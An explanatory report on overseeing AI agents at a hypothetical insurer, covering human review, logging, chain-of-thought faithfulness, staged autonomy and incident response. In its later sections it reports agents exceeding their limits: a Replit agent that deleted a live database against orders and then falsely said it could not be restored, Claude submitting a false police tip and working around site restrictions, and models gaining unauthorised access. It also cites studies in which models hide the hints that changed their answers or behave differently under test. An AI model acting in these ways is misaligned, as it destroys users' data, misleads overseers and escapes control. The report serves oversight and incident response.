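The slower review costs the insurer A$800 more a week and prevents two more wrongful refusals. That is A$400 each, which is small next to a claim worth several thousand dollars. This comparison is a better guide than the average cost per wrongful refusal caught, which is A$200 for the hasty review and A$300 for the slower one. The catch rates are invented, and haste may reduce them by more or less in practice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

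Checking Agent B takes much less work. A 5% sample of its 1,500 weekly refunds is 75 checks, or five hours at four minutes each. If 1% of refunds are wrong, there are 15 bad ones a week, and the sample has about a 46% chance of missing them all. If a fault made 10% of refunds wrong, the sample would almost certainly include several bad ones. One week's sample is therefore likely to reveal a sudden fault but can easily miss occasional mistakes. Over three months the insurer would check 975 refunds and could expect to find about ten errors even at the 1% rate, enough to estimate the error rate roughly.

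### Signs of an empty review

A very high approval rate is an easy warning sign to find, but it doesn't show by itself whether staff are missing errors. Staff who accept 78 of Agent C's 80 recommendations and overturn two may have done perfect work if only two were wrong. If eight were wrong, they caught at most a quarter of the errors. The insurer can tell these cases apart only if it has a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from experienced assessors who decide a random sample of claims without seeing Agent C's recommendations.

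A very short time per case is strong evidence that a review was inadequate. An assessor who closes 80 files in two hours has spent an average of 90 seconds on each, which is too little if the builder's report alone takes ten minutes to read. A long time is weaker evidence of a careful review, since the file may have been open while the assessor was away.

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether assessors catch them. The insurer takes old claims that it now knows it should have paid, changes the names, and puts them in the queue with a recommendation to refuse. Assessors should know that some cases are planted but not which ones, and the system must block any letters about them. Twenty planted cases a quarter would add about 23 minutes of review a week. If assessors normally catch half, they would catch five or fewer out of 20 only about 2% of the time, so a result that low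 is unlikely to be bad luck. The insurer should respond first by checking the screens, workload and targets, because disciplining the assessors would teach them to search for planted cases.

If staff record an opinion before they see the recommendation, the insurer can also count how often they switch from a correct opinion to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this as a way to separate automation bias from other mistakes. An assessor who wrongly refuses a claim has trusted Agent C too much if they had meant to pay it before seeing the recommendation, but has made an ordinary error if they would have refused it anyway.

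Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. Participants in Yan's experiment reported similar levels of control under all three permission systems, although those who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

### Is imperfect review worth having?

Supporters of human review can reply that it does more than catch errors. It may deter dishonesty, since a builder has less reason to inflate an invoice if they expect an assessor to read it. The firm can also learn how the agent fails by investigating each overturned refusal, and customers have a person to appeal to. Even a reviewer who catches only half of the wrongful refusals prevents four a week.

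Approval beforehand isn't always the best way to get these benefits. The insurer can learn about Agent C's mistakes by carefully reviewing a sample of its decisions, and perhaps learn more than from 80 rushed approvals. An appeal works better if it goes to someone who didn't approve the refusal. That person also has new information, since the claimant can now explain what the agent got wrong.

Green's concern about false security is harder to answer. Suppose the insurer had planned to use Agent C only if no more than 10% of its refusals were wrong, then accepted 20% because staff would check them. Reviewers who caught half of the 16 wrongful refusals a week would let eight through, as many as an agent with a 10% error rate would produce without review. Review is worthwhile only if the firm holds the agent to the same standard it would have set without a reviewer. If it does, reviewing all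 80 refusals is justified, because a refusal can do serious harm and the firm can spare the 20 hours a week.

### Using AI to help with the review

The strongest evidence for automated help comes from Anthropic's experiment. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while people blocked 143. In this task, human approval stopped only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

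That result does not apply directly to insurance claims. A dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, but spotting a wrongful refusal may require judging whether a photograph shows fresh damage, and a second AI system may misread the photograph in the same way as the first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

An automated check can also refer the right cases to people without improving their decisions. In Yan's third group, a model selected which of the 18 actions needed human approval. It let eight through and referred ten, including all seven unrequested actions. People still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, found it difficult to help people check an AI system they know is usually right.

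The insurer could use an automated check to divide its 20 hours differently. Suppose the check marks 20 of the 80 refusals as doubtful, including six of the eight wrongful ones. Assessors spend 45 minutes on each doubtful case and five minutes on each of the other 60, which still takes 20 hours. If they catch five of the six in the longer reviews and none in the short ones, three wrongful refusals pass instead of four. But if the check is no better than chance, the 20 marked cases will include only two of the eight wrongful refusals. Even if assessors catch both, six will pass, the same number as with hasty review. The insurer should therefore plant errors among the 60 unmarked cases as well as the 20 marked ones.

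## Keeping records in proportion to the grade

The insurer needs to keep old claims so that it can test its assessors on them, and it needs to know what Agent C read and did to find out why it made a mistake. It needs three kinds of record because different people use them for different purposes. The AI register lists every AI system in the firm, so that managers and auditors can see which systems exist and who is responsible for each. The governance file holds the firm's decisions about each agent, including its grade, tests and approvals. A regulator would ask for this file to find out why the firm let the agent do its job. The action log is a time-stamped record of what the agent received, did and changed, and which permissions it had. Complaints staff and engineers use it to trace what happened in a single case.

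Suppose a claimant complains about a refusal. Complaints staff check the action log and find that Agent C relied on an outdated policy wording. The risk team then looks in the governance file to see whether anyone tested the agent on wording changes, and searches the register for other agents that use the same policy database.

### The register

The Australian Government's Guidance for AI Adoption recommends keeping an up-to-date inventory of every AI model and system in the organisation. It lists eleven items to record for each one, shown here with invented entries for Agent C.

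| Item in the Guidance | Agent C's entry |
|---|---|
| Accountable people | Head of claims, with a named deputy |
| Purpose and business goals | Settle simple home claims within two days |
| Capabilities and limitations | Reads forms, photographs and invoices; tends to mistake old water stains for neglect |
| Origin, fine-tuning and updates | Rented model without fine-tuning; current version since 14 October |
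| Technical requirements and components | Policy database, payment system, weather service, email |
| Training and testing data, and where it came from | Supplier's summary of its training data; the insurer's own old claims for testing |
| Acceptance criteria and test results | Required scores and latest results, with a link to the full tests |
| Impact and risk assessments | Grade 3 for payments and for recommended refusals |
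| Risks and how the firm treats them | Wrongful refusal: an assessor decides every case |
| Audit requirements and outcomes | Internal audit every year |
| Dates of review | Last in September, next in December |

The National AI Centre's *AI systems register template* (2025) is simpler and suits a smaller firm. Its twelve fields include one for foreseeable misuse and one for whether a system is a pilot, in operation or retired, both of which the longer list lacks. It also covers AI features inside common software packages, which a firm could easily overlook because nobody bought them as AI. Firms should copy the wording of this version rather than that of the June 2026 reissue, the Australian Government's *AI register template* (2026), which puts several descriptions beside the wrong fields. For example, the description given for "Registered date" is "Risk level assessment result".

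Neither list has a field for autonomy or permissions, presumably because both cover AI systems in general. The insurer should therefore add the grade of each kind of decision and a link to the agent's permission sheet.

### The governance file

The Guidance also advises firms to document their tests well enough for outside auditors, and to get the accountable person's written authorisation before deployment, with reasons based on the test results. The insurer keeps these documents in the governance file with the reasons for each grade, the permission sheets and any refused requests from the owner.

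The file should include old versions as well as current ones. If a claimant challenges a 2026 decision in 2029, the insurer will need to know which limits applied in 2026. Records can also be lost when a firm retires an agent, particularly if they are in a supplier's account that the firm is about to close. The Guidance recommends deciding before then what to preserve.

### Existing rules and advice on logs

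No Australian law sets out what a private firm must log about an agent. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI gives federal agencies more specific instructions. Criterion AGT.1.3 says agencies must explain how their agentic systems reach decisions, and it suggests recording the model's written reasoning as one way to do so. These explanations should not expose personal or sensitive data. Criterion AGT.2.1 says agencies should capture all the information they need for record keeping, including the prompts that agents write and the inputs and outputs throughout the work.

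AGT.2.1 also covers an agent's memory, the information it stores for later use, and says agencies should set retention periods for it and ways to purge it. Memory and logs need different treatment. If Agent C stored a note that a particular plumber overcharges, the note could affect later claims, and the agent might rewrite it at any time. So the log should show what the memory contained when the agent used it.

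In the EU, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The law prescribes no format, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Like many agents, Agent C is outside the high-risk list, but the insurer could adapt these four items by recording the time, the policy wording, the claimant's documents and the assessor.

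Digital NSW wants agencies to be able to export the inputs, actions, outputs and times behind a decision in case someone challenges it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends readable logs of the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved. The Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to consider what records they will keep of a human decision-maker's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging system, and deployers responsible for configuring it for their own work and protecting the logs against tampering.

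### Records for each grade

Much of this table's content comes from official advice, but none of these sources ties records to a four-grade scale, so the division by grade is a proposal. Each grade includes the records of the grades below it.

| Grade | What the firm adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A register entry, and basic logs of who used the system and when | The Guidance for the register; the logs are a proposal |
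| 2 | Every action, the permission it relied on and its result | Digital NSW for actions and results; recording the permission each time is a proposal |
| 3 | Inputs, sources, versions of the model and its instructions, and the reviewer's reasons | AGT.2.1 for inputs, the Australian Signals Directorate for sources, the Digital Transformation Agency for reasons; versions are a proposal |
| 4 | Protection against alteration, an independent copy and a tested reconstruction of any decision | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* for protection; the copy and the test are proposals |

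The Australian Signals Directorate advises firms to run agents without write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. These precautions belong at every grade. Grade 4 adds protection against alteration by people, including the firm's own staff.

Keeping fewer records at low grades is risky because a grade can turn out to be wrong. If the insurer discovered that assessors had been refusing claims based on Agent A's notes, it couldn't tell from basic logs which documents the agent had summarised. A reasonable compromise is to log more than the grade requires but delete the extra detail after a month or so.

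### The record of one refused claim

This invented record meets the standard for grade 3.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | HC-20418: stained and sagging ceiling after a storm, A$4,300 |
| Decision and grade | Recommended refusal, grade 3 |
| Identity and authority | Agent C's own account; permission sheet, version 6 |
| Versions | Model released 14 October; instructions, version 23; policy wording of March 2025 |
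| Inputs | Claim form, four photographs and a builder's quote |
| Sources | Clause 4.2, which excludes gradual deterioration; a 2023 inspection report |
| Actions | 30 steps on 10 November, from 9:14 to 9:17 am, all within its permissions; one request, to the weather service, failed and the agent did not retry it |
| Recommendation | Refuse under clause 4.2 |
| Agent's stated reason | The staining suggests a long-term leak |
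| What the reviewer saw | The clause, photographs, quote, inspection report and amount at stake |
| Reviewer | Assessor 17, from 11:02 to 11:19 am |
| Reviewer's decision and reasons | Refuse: rings in the stain suggest repeated wetting, and the 2023 report mentions cracked tiles |
| Result | The insurer sent a refusal letter at 11:40 am, explaining how to ask for a review |
| Later events | The claimant asked for a review on 24 November; a second assessor found that 62 mm of rain fell that night, and the insurer paid A$4,300 on 1 December |
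| Deletion date | 1 December 2033, unless there is a dispute |

The most useful entry is the failed request to the weather service. Agent C's explanation didn't mention it, and the first assessor, who took a reasonable 17 minutes, couldn't have known about it. Once the insurer has found the failure, it can search the log for similar ones. If the service was down for an hour, affecting 11 claims, and three of those were refused, staff can reopen the three without waiting for the households to complain. The insurer can also change the reviewer's screen to show any failed step.

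### Storage is cheap and retrieval isn't

Agent C handles 400 claims a week. If each takes 30 steps and each step needs 5 kilobytes, roughly 800 words of text, the log grows by 60 megabytes a week:

400 × 30 × 5 kilobytes = 60,000 kilobytes

That is about 3 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Careless logging can make it much bigger. An agent usually sends the model the whole history of the job at every step, so a log that saved the full text each time would store the first step 30 times. It would grow by about 930 megabytes a week, or 48 gigabytes a year, most of it repetition. Photographs take up even more space, but the insurer can keep one copy of each in its claims system and have the log refer to it.

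Storing 48 gigabytes is still cheap, but searching it is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes meaningful information hard to extract.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) measured how much the organisation of records matters, using 44 runs by agents that develop financial strategies. A language model acting as auditor searched the records for particular pieces of evidence. When the files were arranged by stage of work and linked to one another, the auditor found all of the evidence, and the researchers could replay the decisions in all 44 runs. With the same files in no particular order, the auditor found 43.2% and no replay succeeded. With only the final outputs, it found 27.6%. A human auditor might have done better with the disorganised files, but the insurer would have to pay for the hours. The insurer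 can avoid much of this expense by putting the claim number on every entry in every system and linking each action to the document that prompted it.

### How records fail

Without version numbers, a firm can tell from a log that something went wrong but not what changed. If Agent C's wrongful refusals rose from 8 to 14 a week, the cause could be a new model from the supplier, a revision of the insurer's instructions or an unusual storm. With version numbers, the insurer can compare claims from before and after each change.

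Shared logins hide who acted, and logs can have gaps where an agent's tools run outside the firm's monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking agents' own reports against system logs. This check would reveal, for example, that an agent had reported a payment of A$1,200 when the bank transfer was for A$2,100.

People may have reasons to alter a log too, for example to hide that a supervisor approved a refusal without reading it. A common protection is to store a hash with each entry, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 13. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the insurer should also send the latest hash to an outside party every day. Checking the log against that hash shows whether anyone has since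 changed the entries it covers, but not whether those entries were true when they were written.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. A claim with 30 steps would take about a quarter of a second longer. Because the delay is so short, the insurer could reasonably use hashes for recommended refusals too, even though they are only grade 3.

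### Written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a firm may want to use this text to explain a decision. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, it is the most detailed account available but also the least reliable. The agent writes this text itself, while the other entries in a good log come from systems that the agent can't change.

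Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how often such accounts leave out something important. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, or from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. In about three cases out of ten, someone who read the reasoning wouldn't have learned what had changed the answer.

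These rates depend on the test. A second scoring method raised the overall figure to 82.6%. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints, the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's experiment.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An insurer that saved only Agent C's closing explanation would lose much of what it could have learned from the reasoning. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the insurer should check what it will receive before signing a contract.

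*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions closer to insurance, including loan approvals. In 2,500 applications, changing a sentence about the applicant's religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. Given two applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as acceptable in the other.

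Both experiments used models that are no longer the latest, and hints planted in exam questions are not much like claims work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the wider research and concludes that reasoning models give more faithful accounts than other models but are still far from perfect. Arcuschin and colleagues also mention other researchers' argument that, when a task is complex enough, a model can't reach its answer without writing out its reasoning, which would make the written reasoning more informative.

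The reasoning is still worth keeping because it can provide leads. If Agent C wrote that a claimant's poor English suggested fraud, the insurer should investigate at once. But if the agent made no such remark, that doesn't prove language had no influence. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by changing one detail and comparing the decisions, and the insurer could do the same by rewriting claimants' statements in fluent English. It can do this with real cases only if it has saved the original inputs. An agency that followed the addendum's suggestion to record a model's reasoning but kept nothing else could not run this check.

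### Running a decision again

Repeating a decision with the same model may not give the same result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers from commercial services can vary even when temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses, is zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces some of the variation to hardware and to how many requests the computer processes together. Tiny rounding differences early in an answer can change the reasoning that follows.

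*LLM Output Drift* (2025) compared models on financial tasks and found that small ones gave consistent outputs every time, while a much larger one did so only 12.5% of the time. It recommends the small models for regulated work. Consistent outputs would make audits easier, but a small model could give the same wrong answer every time, so the insurer shouldn't choose one for consistency alone.

Even when a second run produces the same decision, the agent may have reached it differently. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a second run can use other tools or consult other information. It also distinguishes between running an agent on live data and running it on saved responses. If the insurer reran the ceiling claim on live data today, the weather service would probably respond, and Agent C might recommend payment. That result would be useful, but it wouldn't explain the refusal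 in November.

For grade 4, a tested reconstruction should therefore involve more than rerunning the agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes that an auditor should be able to use the records alone to reproduce a sampled decision, or explain why the repeat differs, without relying on the agent's narrative. This is a demanding standard, and none of the studies in the survey recorded all five elements the paper considers necessary. A firm could start by picking 20 decisions at random each quarter and asking someone who had no part in them to establish what the agent read, which version ran, what it did and who approved it.

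### How long to keep the records

A detailed log of home claims contains addresses, bank details and photographs of people's bedrooms. The OAIC explains that under Australian Privacy Principle 11, a firm must take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information it no longer needs for any permitted purpose. A firm can't keep old logs just because they may be useful one day. There are exceptions for Commonwealth records and for information that a law, court or tribunal requires the firm to keep. The law firm Moray & Agnew also treats the need to establish or defend a legal claim as a reason to keep information.

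Firms have often kept too much data. Pitt, a lawyer, observes that the mass data breaches of 2022 and 2023 showed that many large Australian organisations held data they should have destroyed. Allens adds that a firm that fails to destroy information may also be found to have lacked proper procedures or to have protected the data inadequately.

Other rules set minimum periods. The EU's six-month minimum for deployers comes from Article 26(6), on the European Commission's site, and providers have the same minimum under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Both must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, though other laws can change the period. Financial institutions keep their logs with the other documents that financial services law requires. In Australia, companies must keep financial records for seven years, and a customer in most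 states has six years to sue for breach of contract. Six months would therefore be far too short for refused claims. The insurer might adopt this schedule, which is again a proposal:

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Register entry and governance file | Seven years after the agent retires |
| Agent A's basic logs | Six months |
| Agent B's action log | One year, with payment records for seven |
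| Agent C's full record of a paid claim | One year, then a short summary for six more |
| Agent C's full record of a refused claim | Seven years from the final decision |

If the insurer kept everything for seven years, it would hold full records of about 145,600 claims handled by Agent C. Under the schedule it would hold about 45,800, so a data breach would expose less than a third as many. But a claimant who discovered an underpayment in the third year would find only a summary of how Agent C calculated the payment.

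Protecting records against alteration can make them harder to delete, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The insurer can avoid this by storing personal documents elsewhere and putting only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a photograph on schedule and still show that nobody has altered the remaining entries.

Full logs also create a risk in litigation, since a court can order the insurer to hand them over. If the log of Agent C's reasoning at step 18 includes the possibility that storm cover applies, which the agent then dropped, the claimant's lawyer would quote it. Some firms may therefore prefer to record less, but an insurer that keeps only the refusal letter will struggle to defend a correct decision and won't find its own mistakes.

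Deleting records selectively is more dangerous than keeping a long log. The insurer should set its deletion schedule before any dispute arises and apply it to good and bad cases alike. It must stop deleting relevant records once a legal claim is likely, because destroying evidence can be an offence and may lead a court to assume that the records were damaging. In the weather service example, the insurer should keep the records of all 11 affected claims, even if only one household has complained.

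## Testing an agent, widening its autonomy and responding when it fails

The insurer can also test a new agent on the claims it keeps on file. It should first write down what would count as failing, because a team that has spent six months on an agent can find reasons to accept almost any score. The Australian Government's Guidance advises firms to ask suppliers for their test methods and results, and to check these against the firm's own acceptance criteria.

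### From old cases to live ones

A cautious release has six steps:

1. Set acceptance limits in writing.
2. Test the agent on old cases, in a copy of the firm's systems.
3. Run it beside staff on live cases, without letting its decisions take effect.
4. Release it with a person approving every action.
5. Remove approvals in stages, starting where mistakes do the least harm.
6. Restore approvals when the agent hits a trigger that the firm chose in advance.

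Agent B, which now pays refunds of up to A$200 by itself, might have got there like this:

| Stage | What Agent B does | What staff do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases | Decides 1,000 past requests | Compare its answers with the right ones | At most four errors |
| Beside staff | Decides live requests but pays nothing | Decide the same requests without seeing its answers | Staff have explained every disagreement |
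| Full approval | Proposes refunds | Approve each one; a second person rechecks 150 a week | Two weeks without an error in the rechecks |
| Small refunds alone | Pays up to A$50 | Approve larger refunds and check 75 small ones a week | Four weeks without an error in the checks |
| All refunds alone | Pays up to A$200 | Check 75 a week | None |

If the insurer wants an error rate below 1%, a limit of four errors in 1,000 lets it be at least 95% confident that an agent that passes meets that target. A limit of ten, which is 1% of 1,000, would be too loose, because an agent that gets 1.5% wrong has about a 12% chance of making ten errors or fewer by luck.

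Staff decided some of the old cases wrongly, so someone has to recheck the answers before the test. Old cases also contain few attacks, so the insurer should add some, such as an email with hidden instructions to send the money elsewhere. The agent is then tested on current requests while running alongside staff. Live requests give it fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters because some models can detect a test and behave differently.

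### Autonomy that an agent earns

The fifth step follows a principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents proposes that firms relax approval requirements as an agent shows it is reliable, so that wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The deployer should set the conditions for expanding or restricting that autonomy.

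The alternative is to set the level of autonomy once, at the start, often after an impressive demonstration. That is simpler and probably good enough for Agent A, which never acts. For an agent that pays people, the firm needs to know roughly how much evidence is enough to show that the agent is reliable, and the Consensus gives no figure.

### What a run of clean checks can prove

Suppose staff check n refunds, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual method is to find the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

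(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test tasks without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher than 3/n, a run with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time.

At 75 checks a week, staff complete 300 checks of Agent B in four weeks. If they find no errors, the results support an error rate below about 1%, which is acceptable to the insurer for refunds this small. If the true rate is exactly 1%, staff will find about three errors on average, and Agent B will probably fail.

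One error in 300 checks raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the insurer would need about 474 checks in total with no second error, which takes between six and seven weeks. It can't restart the count after each error, because if Agent B's true error rate were 1% and the insurer judged each four-week period separately, it would have about a 48% chance of seeing at least one error-free period within a year. A new count is fair only after the insurer has changed something that plausibly fixes the error.

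The rule also assumes that checkers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half of the errors, the upper bound doubles to 6/n, and 300 clean checks support only an error rate below about 2%. This matters a lot for refused claims but little for refunds, which staff can compare with payment records.

Agent C is wrong in 10% of the refusals it recommends, so the insurer has no good reason to let it refuse claims alone. Without assessors, about 416 households a year would lose money they were owed. If the insurer would accept one wrongful refusal a month from a later version, that version's error rate would have to be below 0.29%, because Agent C recommends about 347 refusals a month. Showing that would take about 1,040 checks without finding an error, which means checking every refusal for 13 weeks. If assessors caught only half of the errors, it would take 26 weeks.

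### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying staged release in a pilot that runs until October 2027, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the second-stage reviews are daily, and the software can choose only from preapproved treatments.

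The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different account, in which two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. A pilot can apply to move on only after physicians have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and the software has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop blocks a patient whom the software must not treat, such as someone who is pregnant. Reviews are weekly in the second stage, followed by monthly samples of at least 10%. The state's version is better because progress depends on results as well as the number of patients.

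If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the error rate would probably be below 3%, and if they found none in 500, below 0.6%. That is useful evidence about a cream that a patient can stop using. But a 95% agreement rule allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, and the long-run disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. Some disagreement is harmless, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams. Agreement can also be misleading if the physician sees the recommendation first and goes along with it.

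The hard stops are harder to verify than they appear from the total number of patients. If only ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the software caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients.

An earlier Utah pilot had the same difficulty. Software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. That averages about 1.3 real-time reviews per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but the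 pilot was still in its first phase and the office considered it too early for firm conclusions.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately, partly because the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects more generally that human review under such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of any staged release, and the objection is strongest where a single mistake can do lasting damage. It is weaker for acne creams, particularly because continuous review has its own problems. Testers who approved a programming agent's commands for Anthropic blocked fewer dangerous ones the longer they worked.

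### Rare harms, new versions and changing customers

Clean checks give little protection against rare, severe harms. Suppose one in 2,000 of Agent C's recommendations would leave a family in a house unsafe to live in. A sample of 300 would include no such case 86% of the time, yet at 80 refusals a week there would be about two a year. The insurer would need about 6,000 clean checks, or 75 weeks of refusals, to show that the rate was below one in 2,000. For harms like this, the insurer should keep human approval however good the agent's record is.

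The rule also assumes that the checks are independent. If all 300 come from a dry month, they are almost no help in predicting how an agent will handle the week after a cyclone, when one misreading could affect every claim.

If the model changes, the inference from earlier checks no longer holds, because staff checked a different system. The insurer can run the new version on the same 1,000 old requests and examine every answer that has changed. This will reveal new mistakes only on familiar cases, so the insurer should also restart its count of live checks from zero. If a supplier changed its model every three weeks, Agent B would never complete its four weeks, which gives the insurer another reason to negotiate for the right to keep an old version.

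Releasing an agent can also change the requests it receives. Once people learn that Agent B pays small refunds without human review, some will falsely claim they were charged twice. The error rate may then rise even though neither the model nor its instructions have changed.

### When to take autonomy back

APRA expects continuous monitoring, but monitoring helps only if the firm has decided what result would make it act. The insurer might use these triggers for Agent B:

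| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Three errors in a week's 75 checks | Staff approve every refund until someone finds the cause |
| A refund to an account that did not make the original payment | All payments stop |
| A new model from the supplier | Agent B tests again on old cases, then returns to refunds of up to A$50 |
| Refunds reach the daily limit twice in a week | Staff examine the requests for fraud or a fault |
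| A mistake harms someone more than the insurer had thought possible | The risk team grades the decision again |

Three errors in the weekly sample is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, chance alone will trigger the alarm about twice a year. If a fault raises the rate to 10%, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off in the first week. With a threshold of two errors, a 1% error rate would produce about nine false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them.

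Software should be able to reduce an agent's autonomy without human approval, but only a person should restore it. Under a similar rule in Utah, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event pauses the agent's autonomous work and returns every case to physicians, and the company must tell the state within 24 hours.

### Two failures

Agent incidents are probably common. In a survey reported by Dynamic Business, 65% of 418 IT and security professionals reported at least one in the past year, although the company that commissioned the survey sells security for agents. Few firms publish details of their incidents, so the best-documented cases tend to come from developers.

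Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its model, Claude, took on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had asked a model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the two-month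 delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), though 18 July to 7 October is 81 days.

Anthropic then suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Such a broad suspension makes some tests less realistic, but it is sensible while a firm is still finding out how far a problem extends. For a deployer, the delay in detection is more worrying. The false tip was marked as spam, but 81 days of undetected payments to the wrong people would be much harder to put right.

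SaaStr, a company that runs events for software founders, had a more ordinary failure in July 2025. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically. An agent working on a copy could not have done this damage. The agent's false claim about restoring the data is also a good reason never to rely on an agent's own account of what it has broken.

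### Stop, preserve, find, notify, repair, regrade

Suppose a supplier changes Agent C's model without the insurer noticing. The new version reads the subtotal on tradesmen's invoices, before the 10% goods and services tax, as the amount to pay. On an A$2,200 invoice, it pays A$2,000. The insurer sends any cut of more than A$500 to an assessor, but on a claim of A$5,000 the shortfall is only A$455, so none of these payments goes to an assessor. The fault affects 200 payments a week. Somebody notices three weeks later, when 600 households are short by an average of A$200 each, or A$120,000 in total.

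The head of claims first stops the harm by withdrawing Agent C's permission to pay. Agent C can still read claims and prepare payments for staff to approve. At ten minutes each, these approvals would take about 53 hours a week. Shutting Agent C down completely would leave staff with much more work and more households waiting.

Before anyone repairs the fault, the insurer copies the agent's logs, instructions and stored memory, records the model version and suspends scheduled deletion. Otherwise, an engineer who corrects the instructions may overwrite the best evidence of what went wrong.

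Finding everyone affected is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier investigation into models that had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed some transcripts. In August it discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

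The insurer can test its search with the rule of three. Agent C made 960 payments in the three weeks, and the search marked 600 as wrong. Staff then check a random 100 of the remaining 360 payments. If all 100 are right, the search probably missed no more than about ten households.

The insurer should write to the 600 households to explain what happened, and pay the shortfall with interest without waiting for them to ask. Some may have lost more than A$200, for example by putting the rest of a bill on a credit card, so the letter should explain how to claim the extra loss. Agent C should then repeat its tests and return to full approval before it makes payments alone again.

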